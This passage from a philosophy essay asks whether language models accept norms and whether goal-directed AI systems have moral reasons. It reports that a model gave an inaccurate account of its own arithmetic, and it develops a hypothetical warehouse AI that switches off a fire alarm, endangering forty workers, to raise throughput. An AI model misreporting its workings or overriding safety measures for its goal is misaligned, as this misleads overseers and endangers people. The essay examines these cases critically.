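A model's plan for a rhyme covers only the line it is about to write, whereas Holmes's plan for being Mrs Hudson concerns a situation he will never face. A model can answer questions about what she should do. To test whether its answer expresses a plan, one could put the same model in a simulation of her house, where it could leave or go upstairs, and see whether it does what it said she should do.

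Khan and colleagues did something a little like this with the application letters. They told the models to rate the letters as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach, roles that they thought shouldn't affect anyone's view of a letter's quality. The role made a significant difference on three of the six contrasts. Brutus's plan for being Caesar doesn't depend on whether he is talking to Caesar or to the conspirators. If a model's view of what a manager ought to prefer depends on its assigned role, it has no settled plan for being the manager.

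Lindsey and colleagues also found that a model's explanation of how it did a sum didn't match its internal computation. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by estimating the size of the answer along one path and working out the last digit along another. When they asked how it got 95, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. They think the model learned to explain sums from explanations in its training data, but learned to do them by a different process.

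Models may learn to talk about norms in one way and act in another. But the example is less damaging to an expressivist than it looks, because the model gave a false *report* of how it had added, and avowing a norm isn't reporting on one's own workings. Most people couldn't say how they recognise a face, let alone what goes on in them when they keep a promise. The example does show that a model's fluent talk about a task and its performance of that task can have separate causes, as happened with the bank's chatbot.

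The rhyme studies don't settle this, because completing a couplet doesn't require accepting a norm, but researchers could apply the same method to norms. Suppose they found features that were active when a model advised Mrs Hudson to fetch a constable, and replaced them with features for confronting the intruder. If this changed both the advice and what the model did in the simulated house, a single state would be producing both, as Gibbard's definition requires, and it wouldn't matter that the model had learned the words from people. If only the advice changed, we would have good reason to call the advice imitation.

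### Conventions among models

Groups of language models can coordinate, as Gibbard's hunters do. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) describes a naming game between copies of Llama 3 70B. Agents meet in pairs, each picks a name from a list, and they succeed if they pick the same one. Over many rounds, groups settled on a shared name. Groups choosing between Q and M settled on M in all 40 runs, while those choosing between F and J settled on F in 24 of 40. When agents could use any letter of the alphabet, they individually favoured A before they had any history of play, and the groups settled on A.

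The agents therefore formed a convention, but a convention needn't involve a norm. The hunters discuss how they *ought* to divide a kill, whereas an agent that switches to M after several failures may only be doing what gets rewarded. To find evidence of a norm, researchers would have to let the agents discuss a member that kept saying Q, then see whether the discussion affected what they did once matching was no longer rewarded.

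### Does a judge need feelings?

Lu raises a different doubt, about whether expressivism could be true of a machine's moral judgements at all. The argument concerns possible future systems with ethics of their own, not today's models. Such a system could work out which moral principles to follow, intend to act on them, and revise them when they conflict. In outline, the argument is:

1. A system could have these three capacities without having any emotions or desires.
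2. According to emotivists, moral judgements express emotions, and according to some other expressivists, they express desires or similar attitudes.
3. So even if these theories are true of human beings, they are "ill-suited" to the system's judgements.

Lu has a similar complaint about standard forms of cognitivism, because the system might not have beliefs in the human sense either.

Gibbard can accept the first premise, but the second doesn't describe his view, which is that "ought" expresses the acceptance of norms or a plan. Following the philosopher Michael Bratman, Lu describes a moral intention as a "plan-like propositional state" that commits an agent to a future course of action, and says that an AI could have one without any feelings or desires. A system that met Lu's conditions would have the kind of state that Gibbard thinks normative judgements express. A planner only needs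 a ranking that settles what to do, and she can have that without feeling drawn to anything. This answers an objection Lu could make, that planning requires preferences and that preferring is a kind of desiring.

Lu also says that if an AI simulated attitudes in code, these would be "tokens in a pipeline rather than genuine mental states". This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, which attributes reasoning and intention to a system on the basis of what it can do. By that standard, a state that functions as acceptance of a norm should count as acceptance. The remark is more defensible as a warning about evidence, since a written statement of a norm isn't the state that would have to govern the system.

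Current language models don't meet Lu's conditions because their principles come from their designers and their training. Lu compares them to Deep Blue, the chess computer that relied on rules its makers supplied, and contrasts Deep Blue with AlphaGo, which discovered moves that human Go players later studied. Gibbard's test is less demanding about where norms come from. People accept norms they got from others, and a model would accept the norms it was given if they governed what it did.

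Gibbard avoids Lu's argument less fully for moral wrongness than for the all-things-considered "ought". His 1990 analysis explains wrongness in terms of norms for guilt and anger. A machine that couldn't feel anger could avow those norms, but it would have no anger for them to govern. The norms might still affect how it treated people who were angry, for instance by stopping it from telling the townspeople to calm down. It is unclear whether that would be enough to count as accepting the norms, because Gibbard explained moral judgement for creatures that have these feelings.

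## Can goal-directed AI systems have normative reasons?

A system is goal-directed if the best explanation of its behaviour is that it selects actions that bring about some outcome. Suppose such a system runs a warehouse, and its owner has set it to maximise the number of parcels that leave the building each day. Dust from the conveyor belts keeps setting off the fire alarm, and every false alarm stops the belts for twenty minutes. The system controls the alarm and forecasts that more parcels would ship with it off, even after accounting for the weeks of work that would be lost after a fire. Its forecasts also include the chance that a fire would kill some of the forty people on the night shift. A supervisor sees that the system is about to switch the alarm off and says, "It ought to leave the alarm on."

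An engineer might reply that, given its goal, the system ought to switch the alarm off. This is the "ought" of rationality, and the supervisor can accept the engineer's claim. She is talking about what the system ought to do morally or all things considered, and philosophers disagree about whether she can be right.

### The verdicts

On Gibbard's 1990 account, the supervisor expresses her acceptance of norms that require anyone in charge of an alarm to leave it on while people are in the building. The analysis involves only her norms, so the system's goal can't exempt it. If she adds that the danger to the night shift is a reason for the system to leave the alarm on, she expresses norms that give this danger weight in its decision. The system must have a choice for these norms to settle, but it needn't accept any norms itself. She will find it harder to say that the system would be doing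 wrong, because Gibbard explains wrongness in terms of guilt and anger, and the system may be incapable of guilt.

On his 2003 account, she plans to leave the alarm on for the case in which she is the system, with its data, controls and goal. She can take the goal into account without adopting it, as Holmes does with Mrs Hudson's outlook. She can also plan to count the danger to the night shift against switching the alarm off, and this plan is her judgement that the danger gives the system a reason not to do so. However, if Ridge's argument about states extends to machines without experiences, she can make these plans only if she can't rule out that the system has experiences.

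Ridge's hybrid expressivism avoids this difficulty, because the system appears only in the supervisor's belief that every standard she hasn't rejected requires it to leave the alarm on. If these are standards for rational agents, they apply to the system only if it is a rational agent.

Harman would disagree with her, because he allows the moral "ought" only where the agent's own goals and intentions give it a reason to comply. The system does have one reason to keep the alarm on, since a fire would stop the belts, but it has already weighed that risk against the gain from turning it off, and the gain is larger. Harman would allow the moral "ought" if the system intended to follow safety rules on the understanding that the people around it intended to follow them too.

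Williams would say the same about the system's reasons, though he leaves open whether "ought" requires a reason. On his view, the night-shift workers' deaths would give the system a reason not to switch off the alarm only to the extent that they would slow the belts.

Harman and Williams both assume that the agent has motivations from which it could deliberate. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) counts a system's representation of its surroundings as a belief, and its target or its ranking of possible outcomes as a desire. By these definitions, many AI systems have both, and the warehouse system would easily qualify. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that a wide range of theories allow language agents, which are systems built around a language model, to have beliefs and desires. These include the theory that thinking takes place in an inner language, which for these agents is English. The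 paper makes an exception for psychofunctionalism, which defines mental states by the roles that psychology finds for them, because a psychofunctionalist may say that these systems' internal workings are too different from ours.

On Street's view, valuing requires more than ranking outcomes, because an agent that values an end must take itself to have reason to adopt the means. If the system merely steers towards higher throughput and takes nothing to count in favour of anything, it has no practical standpoint, and so no reason to leave the alarm on or to switch it off. If it values throughput and nothing else, it has most reason to switch the alarm off.

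The constitutivists' verdicts depend on what they think agency involves. For Velleman, a reason is whatever bears on the aim of making sense to oneself, and a system that knows it maximises throughput makes sense to itself when it switches off the alarm. For Korsgaard, the answer depends on whether the system can step back from its goal and ask whether to act on it. If it can, she thinks it has to value its own reflective nature and that of the people on the night shift, so it has a reason to protect them. A system without this capacity isn't an agent in her sense and has no reasons.

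Robust realists can use Scanlon's relation R(p, x, c, a) to say that the fact that people may burn to death (p) is a reason for the system (x), in its circumstances (c), to leave the alarm on (a). The system's goal could appear only among the circumstances, and realists deny that it affects whether the danger counts in favour of leaving the alarm on. They do require the system to have a general ability to respond to reasons. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that responsiveness to moral reasons doesn't require consciousness. If that is right, a realist needn't find out whether the system feels anything.

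| Position | Does "ought" apply? | Does the system have a reason? | What must the system be like? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm-expressivism | Yes, if the speaker's norms cover it | Yes, if her norms give the danger weight | Able to choose between acts |
| Plan-expressivism | Yes, if the speaker plans to leave the alarm on in its situation | Yes, if she plans to give the danger weight | Able to choose between acts, and perhaps able to have experiences |
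| Hybrid expressivism | Yes, if every standard the speaker hasn't rejected requires it | Yes, if those standards give the danger weight | The kind of agent that the standards cover |
| Harman | Not the moral "ought" | Only the cost of a fire to throughput, which the gain outweighs | For the moral "ought" to apply, it must share intentions with those who judge it |
| Williams | He leaves this open | Only the cost to throughput | For the danger itself to be a reason, deliberation from its motivations must lead it to protect people |
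| Street | No | Only the cost to throughput, and not even that if it values nothing | For the danger itself to be a reason, it must value something that supports protecting people |
| Constitutivism (Velleman) | No | Only what bears on its making sense to itself | It must aim at understanding itself |
| Constitutivism (Korsgaard) | Yes, if it can reflect | Yes, if it can reflect | Able to step back from its goal |
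| Robust realism | Yes | Yes, the danger to people | Able to respond to reasons in general |

The expressivists' "yes" differs from the realists'. Gibbard, like the supervisor, says "yes" as someone with views about fire alarms, whereas a realist thinks the system would have its reason no matter who was judging.

In his 2026 doctoral thesis, *Decision-makers without Reasons*, Graff suggests that none of the main accounts of reasons can convincingly settle whether AI systems have moral reasons. He proposes an account inspired by Wittgenstein, on which present systems and those of the foreseeable future have no moral reasons because they don't share in our "form of life". This is, roughly, the activities and reactions that people have in common and that give their words a use. His account comes close to the view that moral reasons exist only within a community.

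An agent may well have to share our form of life to recognise moral reasons everywhere people would. But the claim that a danger the system can forecast and avert doesn't count against what it does needs a further argument. Without one, someone could say the same of the being in the valley, which shares little of our form of life but can still see that its dam will drown a town.

### Is having a goal enough?

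The four cases below differ in how much the system does with its goal.

A thermostat switches on the heating when the room falls below 19 degrees. It has a target in a loose sense, but a metal strip that bends as it cools explains all the thermostat's behaviour, so we don't need to suppose that the thermostat selects anything. Most philosophers think that only agents can have reasons. Watkins (2025) disagrees in *Reasons for Non-Agents*, arguing that there are reasons for smoke detectors to sound when exposed to smoke, and for Venus flytraps to close on their prey. He thinks this is a serious problem for theories that explain normative reasons by the standards of good practical reasoning, since a smoke detector doesn't reason.

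If Watkins is right, the smoke detector in the warehouse has reasons of its own. Defenders of the usual picture can appeal to a definition like the one in *All Reasons Are Fundamentally for Attitudes* (McHugh and Way 2022), on which normative reasons are considerations that rationally support responses "we can give in light of them". A smoke detector responds to particles in its chamber, but it can't respond in light of the danger to anyone. Defenders can add that when we say it should have sounded, we are using the "should" of function. Even if Watkins's kind of reason exists, it may not help the supervisor. The detector's reason to sound seems to come from what detectors are for, and the owner installed the warehouse system to ship parcels, so any reasons the system has would seem to come from that purpose.

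A chess program compares moves and chooses one, so it is fully goal-directed. We can say that it ought to move its knight, and give the threat to its king as the reason. But it can't ask whether to win. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung treats goal-directedness and acting for reasons as separate dimensions of agency, alongside autonomy, long-term planning and the ability to affect the world directly. The chess program scores high on goal-directedness but may score low on acting for reasons. According to *Agency and Normative Self-Governance*, many philosophers take a similar view of animals, holding that they really do act but can't act on the basis of what justifies an action.

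In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, a reward function scores each result, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program's *policy*, its rule for which action to take in which state, to collect as much reward as possible. Suppose engineers train the warehouse system this way and give it one point for every parcel it ships. The finished policy may forecast how each action will affect throughput and choose accordingly. Or it may consist of many habits that earned points during training, with nothing that represents throughput. In that case, it is doubtful that throughput is the system's own goal, though it was the owner's goal in training it. Two systems that ship the same number of parcels could therefore differ in whether they have the desires that Williams's theory requires.

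A system that can revise its goals seems closer to having reasons, but this depends on how it revises them. If it replaced "parcels shipped" with "parcels delivered undamaged" because the new goal leads to higher profits, it would be pursuing profit as rigidly as it used to pursue throughput. Korsgaard has in mind a system that could ask whether any of its goals was worth pursuing, and could change what it did in response to the answer. Such a system would also have the general ability that realists require, though it might still give a terrible answer, as a coherent Caligula does.

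### A standard of success or a reason to succeed

Some philosophers will say that even the most sophisticated of these goals only tells us what would count as success. The argument goes like this:

1. A goal determines which outcomes count as success, and so which actions are effective.
2. Engineers can give a system almost any goal. By changing a plus to a minus, they could make the warehouse system minimise throughput, and every fact that had favoured an action would then tell against it.
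3. If having a goal gave a system a reason to pursue it, the engineers could create a reason to jam the belts just by changing the sign.
4. Changing the sign can't create a reason to jam the belts.
5. So having a goal doesn't by itself give a system a reason to pursue it.

This is close to Foot's worry that people could create reasons by inventing silly rules. The argument also applies to reasons for taking the means to a goal. If the system has no reason to maximise throughput, the fact that switching off the alarm would raise throughput gives it no reason to do so.

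Those who tie reasons to desires have good grounds to reject step 4. Ronnie has a reason to go to the party because he likes dancing. If his genes or upbringing had made him hate dancing, he would have had a reason to stay home. This isn't puzzling, even though dancing itself would have been the same. People don't choose their most basic desires any more than the system chose its goal. If every goal needed a further reason behind it, the reasons would never end, so some goals must give us reasons without further support.

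The reply shows that a goal can give reasons even if someone else put it there. But Ronnie enjoys dancing and sees the fact that there will be a band as counting in favour of going, rather than merely moving towards dance floors. A realist may say that his enjoyment gives him the reason, while Street may say that the reason comes from his valuing the dancing. A sign in a program would not be enough to give a reason on either explanation. The best version of the reply therefore supports a condition like Street's, that a system has to value its goal before the goal can give it a reason, and the chess program probably doesn't meet that condition.

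A system with a goal may still be required to be consistent. A woman who intends to catch the last train but refuses to leave the house is being inconsistent. She can fix this by leaving or by giving up her intention, and consistency doesn't require one rather than the other. Similarly, if the warehouse system ought to stop putting throughput above everything else, consistency doesn't justify switching off the alarm. Its engineers may have made it unable to give up its goal, but that doesn't count in favour of the goal.

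We can also ask whether people's final goals are open to criticism by argument. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) asks whether intrinsic desires, or desires for something for its own sake, are subject to reasoned criticism. He rejects the answer he gave in *The Moral Problem* and looks for a better one in what it is to be an agent. If this approach succeeds, a system that desires only throughput could be failing by a standard that applies to every agent. Smith would then have to answer Enoch's question about why the system should care whether it is a good agent.

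### Designing systems around reasons

Researchers in machine ethics, which tries to build machines that behave acceptably, have begun to use philosophers' notion of a reason. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, apply it to reinforcement learning. Metanormative theory extends the questions of metaethics from morality to prudence and other normative subjects. Knoks and Slavkovik complain that engineers usually let people train or rate an agent without asking whether the ratings are suitable. The only justification the resulting agent can give for its actions is the uninformative "it maximized the reward".

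Knoks and Slavkovik understand a reason as a fact that favours an action, and "normative reason" is used in the same sense here. They point out that an outweighed reason is still a reason. If you break a promise to meet a friend for dinner because you have to save a drowning child, the promise still favoured going, which helps explain why you feel you should apologise.

They then ask which parts of a reinforcement-learning system these ideas fit. They first take at face value the textbook description of an agent that maximises *its own* reward, so the reward function sets a standard of self-interest. An action is locally good for the agent if its reward is positive, and right if it belongs to the best overall policy. Suppose the warehouse system can stop the belts for an hour to clean out the dust. It would handle fewer parcels during that hour but more than make up for them later, so stopping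 is locally bad but still what the system ought to do by that standard. The fact that an action would bring a positive reward can then be described as a reason to do it.

Knoks and Slavkovik see two problems with that description. First, there are usually several reasons for and against an action, whereas the reward function gives a single number. Smoking a cigarette, for example, brings pleasure now and damages your health, and these seem to be two different considerations. Second, and more importantly, reasons come in different kinds, such as promises and harms, and they should be more than numbers that you can always add up.

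The same problems arise for morality if engineers add a separate moral reward function. There is a further difficulty, which one of their examples brings out. In a 2016 paper, Abel, MacGlashan and Littman described an agent that doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake a cake for three people or to kill them. In one state baking earns 1, in the other killing earns 3, and the agent can ask a companion which state it is in. If the two states are equally likely, every other result earns nothing and asking is free, the expected rewards are:

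- bake at once: ½ × 1 = 0.5
- kill at once: ½ × 3 = 1.5
- ask, then act on the answer: ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2

Asking first is the best policy, and Abel and his co-authors considered it the sensible one. Knoks and Slavkovik point out that, by this reward function's standard, killing three people is morally right whenever the companion says so. The agent would have a "reason" to kill them in the sense that killing earns a reward of 3. That isn't a normative reason in the sense used here unless we also have grounds to accept the standard, and calling the reward function moral doesn't provide them.

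Knoks and Slavkovik prefer a design by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues that gives each value its own reward function and ranks the values. This design can accommodate different kinds of reason. But the ranking never changes, and most philosophers think that a consideration which matters more in one situation can matter less in another. If the warehouse system always ranked safety above throughput, it would leave the alarm on, but it might also stop the belts permanently, because running them slightly increases the risk of fire.

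Other designs represent reasons explicitly. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) adds a "reason-based shield" to a reinforcement-learning agent, using a logic of reasons developed by the philosopher John Horty. In the warehouse, a shield of this kind could work as follows:

1. Its designers give the system a list of rules, such as "if people are in the building, keep the alarm on" and "if orders are waiting, keep the belts running", and an order of priority among them.
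2. The system's sensors report that people are in the building and orders are waiting, so both rules apply.
3. The false alarms bring the two rules into conflict, and the rule about people has priority.
4. The shield removes "switch off the alarm" from the list of available actions, and the rest of the system chooses whichever remaining action will ship the most parcels.
5. If the system gets a case wrong, a human or other "moral judge" tells it which reason it should have acted on, and the system revises its rules or their order.

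*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes an agent of this type that must rescue drowning people without pushing anyone off a bridge. If it ranks these two reasons wrongly, someone can correct the ranking. On this account, an action is morally justifiable if normative reasons sufficiently support it, which depends on whether the agent's reasoning is in fact sound. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) adds that designers can use normative reasons without committing to a single ethical truth.

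Knoks and Slavkovik cite Federico Faroldi's *Reasons-based artificial agents* (2026) as one of the few approaches in machine ethics and value alignment that appeal to normative reasons, in a field that otherwise uses little metanormative theory. "Reason" in this approach therefore means a normative reason, as it does here, whereas a reward is at most a reason relative to the standard its designers chose.

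In Horty's logic, a reason is the premise of a rule that allows exceptions, and a simple order of priority doesn't let several weak reasons combine to outweigh a strong one. Graff develops a version that assigns numbers to the premises and rules, so that a system can add reasons together and represent higher-order reasons, which are reasons that bear on other reasons. He suggests that a system could learn the numbers by the method engineers use to train neural networks. Graff's version is more flexible, but Knoks and Slavkovik's doubt about adding up reasons applies to it too.

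All these designs give a system *representations* of normative reasons, and a representation can be wrong. If the designers had written "if the boss is watching, look busy", the system would process that rule in the same way. An expressivist can say that the rules encode norms the designers accept, and a realist can say that they record facts the designers believe they have found. Writing the rule doesn't give the system a new reason on either view. It might on Harman's view, if the system came to intend to follow the rule rather than merely having its options removed.

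The rules could supply motivating reasons even if they don't create normative ones. Suppose the supervisor asks why the alarm stayed on, and an engineer says, "Because there were people in the building." Graff argues that such explanations are misleading because we can't attribute motivating reasons to AI systems on either of the main accounts of those reasons. Schmidt, Baum and colleagues defend the opposite view in *The Reasons of AI Systems*, arguing that it can be fitting to explain a system's outputs by its own practical reasons. They start from the premise that we use these systems because they work so well for us. The engineer's answer is at least informative, since the supervisor learns from it which fact made the difference and what would happen if everyone went home. Whether that fact motivated the system or merely triggered a filter depends on whether the shield is part of the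 agent or a restraint on it.

### Compliance, blame and the people in charge

Even if the supervisor is right that the system has a conclusive reason to leave the alarm on, the system could still switch it off. A shield could also keep the alarm on in a system that has no reasons at all. To predict what the system will do, she needs to know how it works and how it has behaved in similar conditions. Knoks and Slavkovik warn that moral behaviour learned from human feedback doesn't carry over to new environments. Graff doubts that we can trust AI systems to behave morally across a wide range of situations, because they lack the skill to see which features matter, though he thinks it may be feasible in limited domains. A warehouse may be limited enough for a rule about alarms, but someone still has to anticipate hazards the rule doesn't cover, such as pallets stacked against the fire exit.

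Blame is a separate issue, since an agent can have a reason to do something without being responsible for failing to do it. A small child playing with matches, for example, may have a reason to stop but not be responsible for carrying on. Dai discusses three conditions for responsibility proposed by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. The agent must face a choice in which it could do something good or bad, have the understanding and evidence to make normative judgements about its options, and have the control to choose between them. The warehouse system meets the first condition. It may not meet the second, because it can forecast deaths, but a forecast isn't a judgement that the deaths matter. Dai concentrates on control, because a system that can represent the judgement that one action is better may be unable to act on it. The warehouse system might be in this position if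 training has tied its every action to throughput. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, makes accountability depend on whether a system is committed strongly enough to the relevant norms, and proposes a test of this that researchers could carry out. According to a realist, a system could fail the test and still have a reason to protect the night shift.

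The owner's position is much clearer. She chose the goal, gave the system control of the alarm and sent forty people to work in the building. The danger to them is a reason for her to change the arrangement, and even Harman can say that she ought to, if she shares the usual intentions about not harming others. Dai recommends treating AI as the outcome of political processes, which directs attention to the people who decide what a system is for. Those people can take the alarm out of its control and clean the dust off the belts without first settling whether the system has reasons.
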